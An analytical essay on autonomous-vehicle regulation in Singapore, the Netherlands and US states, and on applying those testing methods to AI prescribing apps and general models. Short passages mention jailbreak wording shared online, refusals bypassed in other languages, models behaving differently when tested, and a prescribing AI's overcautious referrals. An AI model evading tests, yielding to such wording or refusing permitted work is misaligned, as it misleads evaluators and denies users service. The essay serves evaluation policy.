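Slides that de Boer showed at a 2024 conference in Malaysia list "linking with other countries to align on standards and testing" among CETRAN's tasks. They also show how much Singapore borrows from abroad. CETRAN's cybersecurity checklist cites TR 68 alongside British, European and American guidance and many ISO standards. The legal form of the AV sandbox came from within Singapore, where the sandbox for financial technology has the same structure.

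The centre's best-documented foreign tie is with TNO and TÜV SÜD, whose researchers developed a scenario-based method with Nanyang Technological University. TNO's researchers have since written about assessment under European and UN rules, so ideas from the Singapore project could reach other regulators without anyone citing TR 68. Simmons and colleagues list such expert networks among the main ways policies spread. These networks are hard to trace, and a search for citations would understate Singapore's influence if much of it spread through them.

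Secrecy probably limits that influence too, because foreign regulators can't copy thresholds that Singapore's LTA doesn't disclose. Hong Kong did publish its distances, and they appear in another regulator's document.

### Permits and rankings as credentials

A company that expands to another country brings its existing permits with it. According to de Boer's slides, past vehicles in Singapore were developed locally, and in 2024 he still listed how to treat vehicles proven overseas as an open question. The LTA now has a separate track for them. Foreign records therefore changed Singapore's procedure, but Singapore did not adopt the rules under which companies had earned them.

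Permits are a poor way to spread rules, because they show that a vehicle was approved but seldom show what it had to do to pass. For example, Neolix's announcement of its Singapore pass in November 2026 did not include enough detail for regulators elsewhere to judge how hard the test was.

Approvals that rely on earlier approvals can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a second regulator approves a robotaxi mainly because the first one did, and a third is reassured by both. The company now has three permits, but they all depend on the first regulator's evidence. Simmons and colleagues warn of this kind of herding, in which decision-makers follow a few leaders and set aside their own knowledge. A regulator can guard against it by asking what each earlier authority tested for itself.

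Rankings make it easy to see which countries to imitate. In 2020 the consulting firm KPMG ranked 30 countries on their readiness for AVs and put Singapore first, ahead of the Netherlands. It grouped its measures into policy and legislation, technology, infrastructure, and consumer acceptance, so a government could improve its country's ranking by passing a law before any driverless service existed there. China ranked 20th, but five years later Singapore's operators chose driving systems from Guangzhou for the Punggol shuttles.

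Singapore was well prepared for trials, and KPMG's ranking was not meant to predict which country would build the best software. But a government that copied Singapore's trial rules to improve its own rank would not have gained a test centre or engineers by doing so.

### One national approval and the European Union

In April 2026, the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a case that shows how far one country's approval can reach. Despite its name, the system only assists the driver. The RDW stresses that the driver must watch the road and remains responsible, and sensors monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

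The RDW approved Tesla's FSD under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which lets a member state approve technology that has no harmonised rules yet (heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, but other countries could recognise it individually, and a committee vote could extend it to the whole EU. Nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch by late November, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Finland was among the latest (Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026)). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing 65% of the population. The committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and is due to meet again on 15 December.

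The Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population, so its vote alone has little effect. It gained influence by finishing its review first, because every later authority could start from that review.

Few small states could repeat RDW's review of Tesla's system. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also checked Tesla's data, including 1.8 million km driven in Europe, and required the company to report monthly instead of yearly after approval.

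The early results are harder to assess. After a parliamentary debate on 16 June, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". In Singapore, a vehicle is involved in an injury accident roughly once every 1.2 million km. At that rate, ordinary cars would have been in about 20 injury accidents over the same distance. Dutch roads may be safer than Singapore's, but how to interpret the RDW's report still depends a good deal on which incidents it counts as relevant.

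Some countries were slower to agree, and that seems to have helped. In June a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the EU-wide rollout unless Tesla made changes (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). The software could exceed speed limits by up to 50%, and in November the RDW approved a cut to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h, and a car needs nearly twice the braking distance at 75 as at 55. The RDW also approved a plainer name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla requested the changes and may have had several reasons, but it still needed votes, and a country that recognises a foreign approval on the first day gives up that leverage.

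Mutual recognition also lets a company concentrate its pressure on one authority. According to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla pushed the RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. The RDW still examined the system for more than 18 months, and in March it publicly contradicted Tesla's announcements about the timing (Electrek, 2026).

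The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could open Europe's roads to Tesla's system based on a single national approval. The worry is fair if the other member states only read the Dutch conclusions. A small member state could at least test the system on its own speed signs and junctions, which would take days rather than months.

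Singapore's approvals can't spread in this way, because the LTA authorises a particular operator to run vehicles in a particular area, such as Punggol.

### How AV laws spread among American states

Pedro Robles and Daniel Mallinson of Penn State tested some of these mechanisms on AV laws in the United States. In *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), they combined a statistical analysis of pairs of states with interviews. Analyzing pairs lets researchers study which other states a given state follows, as well as when it acts. They interviewed 13 officials in 12 states, according to Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*.

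Robles and Mallinson concluded that learning, not competition between states, was the main cause of early adoption. Intergovernmental organisations and private companies helped pass on the lessons. Income per person, ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced which states adopted AV policies.

The result is plausible but tentative. Officials are more willing to tell an interviewer that they learned from a neighbour than that they undercut one. States also learned from companies, and what a company seeking access tells a state about AVs may be a sales pitch. Similar states may also want similar laws without having learned from each other. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* notes that learning and shared preferences could both explain the patterns in how state policies spread, and that since 2000 political alignment has predicted those patterns better than distance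 has.

Mallinson and Jansa also found that key results change depending on when a study stops, after examining 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. AV laws are still spreading. Legislators in 25 states introduced 67 AV bills in 2025, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025). A study of the next ten years might find more competition among states, because they now have robotaxi services to compete for.

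The decision to legislate also spread more widely than any common text. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, counted 18 states that had authorised road testing but only five that had addressed vehicle data privacy. Even the testing laws set different conditions.

### Whether competition for trials lowers standards

Mallinson and colleagues describe how a race to the bottom could start. A company picks a place with favourable rules, then urges other places to match them. They add that the same process can produce a race to the top.

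Arizona is the usual example of the first kind. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the safety operator was looking at a phone.

Arizona clearly competed for Uber by requiring less of it. It is less clear whether that caused the death, because California did not require test cars to pass an official driving exam either. A California permit would have required Uber to report how often its operators had to take over, which might have alerted somebody to how much the software depended on them.

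The opposite claim is that demanding tests attract companies. Tech Wire Asia's *How the LTA’s TR68 fuelled Singapore’s autonomous vehicle agenda* argued that clear standards immediately made Singapore attractive to AV companies. It cited a forecast by Fitch that TR 68 would give developers targets and remove much of the uncertainty, but named no company that came for this reason. The timing gives the claim little support, since TR 68 appeared in 2019 and the fleet grew quickly only in 2026, after the LTA had arranged for operators to run services in Punggol. The prospect of running a real service seems more likely to attract companies than a standard.

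Companies can plan around a strict rule if it is clear. They can prepare for a published requirement of 41,000 km, even if it is expensive, but not for an easy test whose date and pass mark are unknown. California requires more than most places and has kept its largest developer, so companies seem to accept strict rules where the market is big enough. A small market probably suffers more from delay, as Denmark did.

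A small state that wants to compete for trials would therefore do better to promise a quick decision than to lower the pass mark. Singapore already quotes about 12 weeks for machines on public paths, and it could set a similar timetable for road vehicles.

California may soon provide better evidence, because the testing distances it began requiring in April 2026 mainly burden newcomers. If small developers move their test cars to Arizona or Nevada over the next two years, that would show that strict rules drive some companies away. A race to the bottom would begin only if California then shortened the required distances to win them back.

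## Applying the same methods to other AI systems

Mary Cummings, an engineer who had advised the US vehicle safety agency, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that chatbots and driving software both work by statistical guessing and can both fail in ways their developers did not predict. If she is right, a regulator that has learned to examine a self-driving shuttle should find it easier to examine other AI systems, such as a program that prescribes medicine.

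In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that developers of other AI systems define an operational design domain (ODD), as AV makers do, because nobody can list a system's hazards without knowing what people will use it for. This is difficult for general-purpose models, which companies sell for almost any use. Raji, Bender and colleagues had argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a high test score can't establish general ability, because any test is a finite set of particular tasks. A road test has the same limit, but the examiner knows what task the vehicle must perform.

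### An acne app and a general-purpose model

The AV methods transfer best to a system with one narrow task. The start-up Nolla Health has such a system in Utah, an app that assesses photographs of an adult's face along with medical information, then prescribes acne treatment. The app can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

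| AV method | The acne app | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Adults with acne that is not severe, and a short list of creams and gels | Whatever users ask, within a usage policy |
| Scenario coverage | Cases sorted by skin tone, photo quality and medical history | A sample from an open-ended range of requests |
| Staged release | A doctor approves each prescription, then checks afterwards | A few users get access first, then more |
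| Incident reporting | Harm that someone can trace to a prescription | Harm that the developer may never hear about |

The app's ODD is unusually clear. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs. Referring a patient to a doctor is the app's equivalent of a minimal risk condition, and is much easier than stopping a shuttle safely in the middle of a junction, because a patient with acne can wait a day. But the app has to recognise when a patient is outside its ODD, and it presumably knows about a pregnancy only if the patient mentions it, whereas a shuttle can detect heavy rain with its sensors.

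Scenario coverage would also carry over. An assessor could collect past cases from skin clinics, sort them by tags, as TNO's researchers do with traffic scenarios, and run thousands of them overnight without a track. Lighting would need a tag here too, since many patients will photograph themselves in a dim bathroom. The weakness is that clinic records could misstate exposure, or how often each kind of case will occur, because people who go to a clinic may differ from people who choose an app that starts at $4.99 a month.

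This method has a more basic problem with general-purpose models. Weighting scenarios by frequency makes sense for traffic, where people are almost never trying to cause a failure, but some of a model's users look for failures on purpose. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in ten million. Once somebody finds wording that works and posts it online, people can cause the failure as often as they like. The assessor therefore needs to know whether a determined person can produce the failure at all, which is hard to tell from the average rate.

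Staged release also works differently when people can download the model. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, with the largest last. This gave researchers time to look for misuse, but OpenAI could not undo any stage, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it, just as Grab can take its shuttles off the road.

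A vehicle collision happens at a known place and leaves damage and a recording, whereas a chatbot's bad medical advice may reach only one person, who may never connect it with what happened next. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that Sean McGregor (2021) described and modelled partly on aviation's records, depends heavily on news reports. Its entries are useful for learning what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from them without knowing how often the systems were used.

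Updates can make earlier test results out of date for both autonomous vehicles and other AI systems. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may find that the developer has replaced the version the hospital tested. Singapore's airport guidance defines which changes make a vehicle count as a different one, and buyers of AI could use a similar definition. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from observing it.

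### Two doctors and no baseline

Driving has a rough human baseline in injuries per kilometre, but no such figure exists for most tasks that people give to AI. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models and found shortcomings in how researchers had produced them.

The results of an earlier Utah pilot depend heavily on how cases are counted. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions, which covered 192 drugs when the pilot began. In the first published results, quoted by Human Progress, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations.

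"At least one of two" is a generous rule. If the physicians had judged independently and each had agreed with the AI with probability *q*, the chance that at least one agreed would be

1 − (1 − *q*)² = 0.97

which gives *q* ≈ 0.83. Both would then have agreed in only about 68% of cases. Real physicians share training and guidelines, so their judgements are not independent and the true gap is probably smaller. Still, the same set of answers could support a headline of 97% or something well below it.

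In the other 28% of cases, the AI referred the patient to a physician. The physicians thought that 31% of these referrals, or about 9% of all requests, were overcautious. It is better for a new system to be too cautious than not cautious enough, but unnecessary referrals, like a shuttle's stops for empty bags, use up the human labour that automation was meant to save.

### Removing the doctor

Utah has about 3.5 million people, fewer than Singapore. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a company and the relevant licensing agency to relax a state rule for a limited time. Nolla's one-year pilot under such an agreement began in October 2026.

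The pilot removes human approval in three stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the second stage covers 500 patients, with daily reviews, so it could end at the 500th or the 600th patient.

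The state's own description has a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription. The company may apply to move to weekly retrospective reviews only if the physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. These may be general terms for pilots of this type, whereas Nolla is bound by the protocol attached to its agreement.

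In the first stage, the doctor has more control than a safety operator does, because the doctor can take as long as the case requires and nothing reaches the patient without the doctor's approval. The nearest AV equivalent is a German technical supervisor approving a proposed manoeuvre.

In the second stage, the doctor sees the decision only after the AI has made it. The delay matters less for acne cream, because a doctor who spots an unsuitable prescription can phone the patient, and one night's use will rarely do much harm. Retrospective review is therefore a real safeguard where mistakes cause harm slowly and can be reversed. It would be a poor model for an AI that gave insulin doses. For autonomous vehicles, the equivalent would be removing the operator and watching the video the next day, which would offer almost no protection because a pedestrian could already have been hit.

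The third stage relies on sampling, which catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them unsuitable. A random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. It would be better to sample at random and also check every case close to a limit, such as acne just below the severity at which the app must refer the patient.

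Utah is ahead of the LTA in one respect, because it publishes its conditions for advancing. It also specifies when the company must return to closer oversight. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review.

Patients can also ask for a human doctor at any time, free of charge, whereas pedestrians on Punggol Field Walk cannot choose whether to share the road with the shuttles.

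### What agreement measures

Nolla has announced that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That would meet the state's 95% threshold, but agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of good treatment. If a poor photograph hides the problem, the doctor and the AI may make the same mistake. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first is also likely to accept any reasonable option. A fairer test would have the doctor choose a treatment before seeing the suggestion.

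Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knows this will hesitate to overrule the AI, and deferring to it raises the agreement rate.

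Small samples add more doubt, because a system that doctors would agree with 92% of the time in the long run still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in a first batch of 100 cases. The type of disagreement also matters more than the count. Utah is right to treat missed hard stops, such as giving tretinoin to a pregnant patient, separately from trivial disagreements like preferring one gel to another.

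Doctronic's agreement had the coverage problem. At first, the company could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, barely more than one for each of the 192 drugs. A record built mostly on blood pressure tablets could have let the AI renew antidepressants by itself. Under the revised terms, each group of drugs advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state must still approve each advance. An AV regulator makes the same correction when it asks for kilometres at night and in the rain as well as a total. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

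The correction followed a dispute. On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, TechTarget reported. The Utah Department of Commerce added in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state had no interest in any company's finances. The board has since set up a group that meets with the office to discuss proposals. Singapore's AV programme has no comparable second body.

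### What counts as a human in charge

Every prescription in the Utah pilots is issued under a human physician's licence. In the later stages of the acne pilot, that physician may not see the prescription before it is issued, and may never see it. Singapore's proposed AV law would deal with a similar problem by shifting responsibility to companies.

Utah now seems to be moving the same way. On 24 November 2026, its AI office posted draft legislation that defines meaningful review. A licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and be able to reject it. Nonalgorithmic explains that review would not count if it covered only a sample of outputs, happened afterwards, or was done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

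Under that definition, the acne app has no meaningful review after its first stage. The draft would allow such systems to operate only under a sandbox agreement, so the pilot could still run, but a company couldn't describe a weekly sample as supervision. AV regulators could apply the last part of the definition to remote operators who supervise too many vehicles.

The draft would also treat anyone who controls an autonomous system, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to disable it, as a health care provider open to malpractice claims. A patient could recover the full amount from any of them. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had criticised Doctronic's contract as unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial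 Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

The same contract states that it is not an endorsement and forbids publicity that implies one. Patients may not notice the distinction, however, because Nolla has announced that it "secured regulatory authorization".

Utah's sandbox can relax state rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's report whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review and, if so, whether it had received any. Singapore has no federal government above it, so permission from its sandbox is easier to interpret.

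About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found ways that a hostile user might exploit the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, but patients and pharmacists had mentioned convenience.

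### Europe's late sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in which companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. A state may share one with its neighbours or join an existing one.

An AI Act sandbox waives less than Singapore's AV sandbox and mostly provides advice. The company and the authority agree on a plan. If the company follows it in good faith, it does not face administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. At the end, the company gets a report that it can use to help show compliance, though the report is not an approval.

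A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The delay was hard to avoid, as only Spain had an AI sandbox running in August 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. Five other states were building one, four said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans.

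Spain, a larger country, has hosted 12 high-risk systems in its sandbox. Two small member states, Denmark and Luxembourg, opened AI sandboxes in 2024 that at first mainly gave advice on data protection. Malta's Digital Innovation Authority runs an older, voluntary programme that helps developers prepare for a technology audit. The research service evidently did not count any of these three programmes as a working AI Act sandbox in 2025, although they could become one.

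The new timetable gives companies little time to prepare. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that enters a sandbox on the last day it is permitted to open would have four months to learn what the rules require before they apply. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

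A country the size of Malta may not have enough applicants to justify staffing its own sandbox. It might get only two or three a year, each in a different field, and would need staff who understand products as different as medical devices and hiring software. Joining a neighbour's sandbox looks more sensible. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox with priority for smaller firms, which the law firm CMS expected to open in 2028. A small member that relied on either would lose some local knowledge, but that matters less for hiring software than for a shuttle that drives through local junctions.

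### What Britain's financial sandbox improved

Most governments that set up sandboxes have had little evidence that they work. The best evidence comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016.

The FCA's own review a year later covered two groups of applicants. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146, and 41 went on to test. In the first group, about 90% of the firms that completed testing were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the FCA had picked promising firms and some would have found investors anyway.

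In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche tried to separate the sandbox's effect on funding from any advantage the chosen firms already had. They compared changes in firms' funding after they entered the sandbox with changes at firms that did not enter. Because the FCA admitted firms in groups, they could also compare early entrants with later ones. The FCA had accepted both, so this second comparison removes much of that advantage.

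Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than those that did not. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, so a 10% chance in a given period would become 15%. The researchers thought the sandbox reduced investors' doubts about the firms and lowered the cost of dealing with regulation.

This is good evidence about funding, but not evidence that customers were safer or that the FCA wrote better rules as a result. Safety and better rules are the main reasons for putting driverless shuttles in a sandbox. Investors may also have treated admission as an endorsement, which Utah's contract prohibits companies from suggesting.

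The design would be hard to repeat for AVs, because Singapore has a handful of operators and no later group large enough to compare them with. AI pilots might suit it better. If Utah had more suitable applicants than it could supervise, it could choose at random which ones start first and use the others as a comparison for a few months. It could then measure whether patients got treatment sooner and how many had side effects. Utah's office should find this attractive because it exists partly to gather evidence, but the companies that had to wait would dislike the delay.

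### Singapore's tests without a pass mark

Singapore's programmes for testing other AI systems are much less strict than its regime for AVs. AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022, is a set of software tests and checklists that companies use on their own systems. It covers eleven principles, such as transparency and human oversight. The software tests address only three: fairness, robustness and explainability. For the rest, the company answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents.

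AI Verify produces a report on an AI system, but it does not certify the system, set a pass mark or guarantee safety. Companies do not need a report before offering their products in Singapore. Using AI Verify is like hiring an AV test track for practice, with no examiner present.

The original tools suited systems that sort or predict, such as a model that scores loan applications. They could not test chatbots, so in 2024 Singapore released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit that runs standard tests on language models and helps people probe them for weaknesses. By then the AI Verify Foundation, which includes Google, Microsoft and IBM, was maintaining the software, and anyone could download and change it.

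The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 came closer to what CETRAN does. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. They tested finished applications rather than the underlying models. This restores something like an ODD, because an application such as a bank's assistant has a known job, known users and a short list of mistakes that would matter.

The pilot's report found that suitable test data rarely existed, so the testers had to create realistic cases, often with help from people who knew the work. It also advised testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might fetch the wrong patient's record and still write a plausible summary. Testers often used a second AI model to grade the answers, which saves time, but the report warned that people need to check the grader.

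These lessons about method are useful, but they do not establish how safe the 17 applications were, because the organisations volunteered, had no common threshold to meet and could choose what to have tested. Later in 2025, Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The term "sandbox" is used loosely, since participants mainly get help with testing rather than an exemption from a law.

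Whether AI Verify has been adopted abroad depends on what counts as adoption. In 2023, Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a document matching AI Verify's items to those in the institute's own risk framework, so a company can reuse work done for one when applying the other. Singapore later did the same with an international standard on AI management. These mappings make AI Verify easier to use abroad, but they required no other government to change anything.

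Southeast Asia provides a better example of influence. In 2024, the regional association ASEAN issued a guide to AI governance that follows the structure of Singapore's earlier Model AI Governance Framework, down to its main headings. This similarity is close to the textual evidence that would show borrowing between AV rules. But the guide is voluntary and concerns how companies organise themselves. There is no clear case of a foreign regulator requiring an AI Verify test.

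### Influence without access

Singapore's record gives some support to the idea that small states can lead. Writing and testing a method takes a few dozen capable people, and a small government can bring banks, hospitals and regulators together. Singapore and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states in 2024, on the reasonable view that many governments face the same shortage of staff. Companies may also accept a small state's tests more readily than those of a government promoting its own AI industry.

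A small state may be better than the developer at finding some failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Tamil, or in the mixture of languages that people in Singapore speak. Testing for this requires local speakers and access to the finished product, which anyone can buy.

The case against applying these methods to other AI systems concerns what a buyer can't see. A government needs the developer's cooperation to learn how a model was trained or to examine it before release. The largest developers are in the United States and China, and if a small country demanded more than they wished to give, they might release their products there later or not at all. That threat is more serious than in the AV market. A district can manage without ten shuttles, but nearly every office in the country would now complain if the government lost access to the leading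 models.

Foreign AV suppliers must put vehicles on local streets, where officials can stop them, but an AI model can run on servers abroad and reach users through a browser. The state can block it, but that is a drastic response to a missing document, and some users would get round the block.

The state does have power over whoever uses the model for regulated work. A hospital needs a licence and a bank needs a charter, and neither can move abroad to avoid a test. Utah regulates its prescribing apps this way, by setting the terms on which the company and the physician may practise. Singapore could require an independent test before an AI system makes medical or lending decisions without meaningful review, and exempt ordinary office chatbots. If the developer refused to give the hospital enough information to pass the test, the hospital would have a strong reason to buy from another developer.

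This would not work for harms that can happen without a licensed user, such as a person using a chatbot to write a convincing fraud. For those, a small state depends on the developers and their home governments, and can at best test the released product and share its findings. Singapore has taken part in joint tests with other countries' AI safety institutes, so its findings are more likely to reach a developer than if it wrote alone as a small customer. Its own institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, which also runs CETRAN, and the two could share methods for testing a foreign company's software without seeing inside it.
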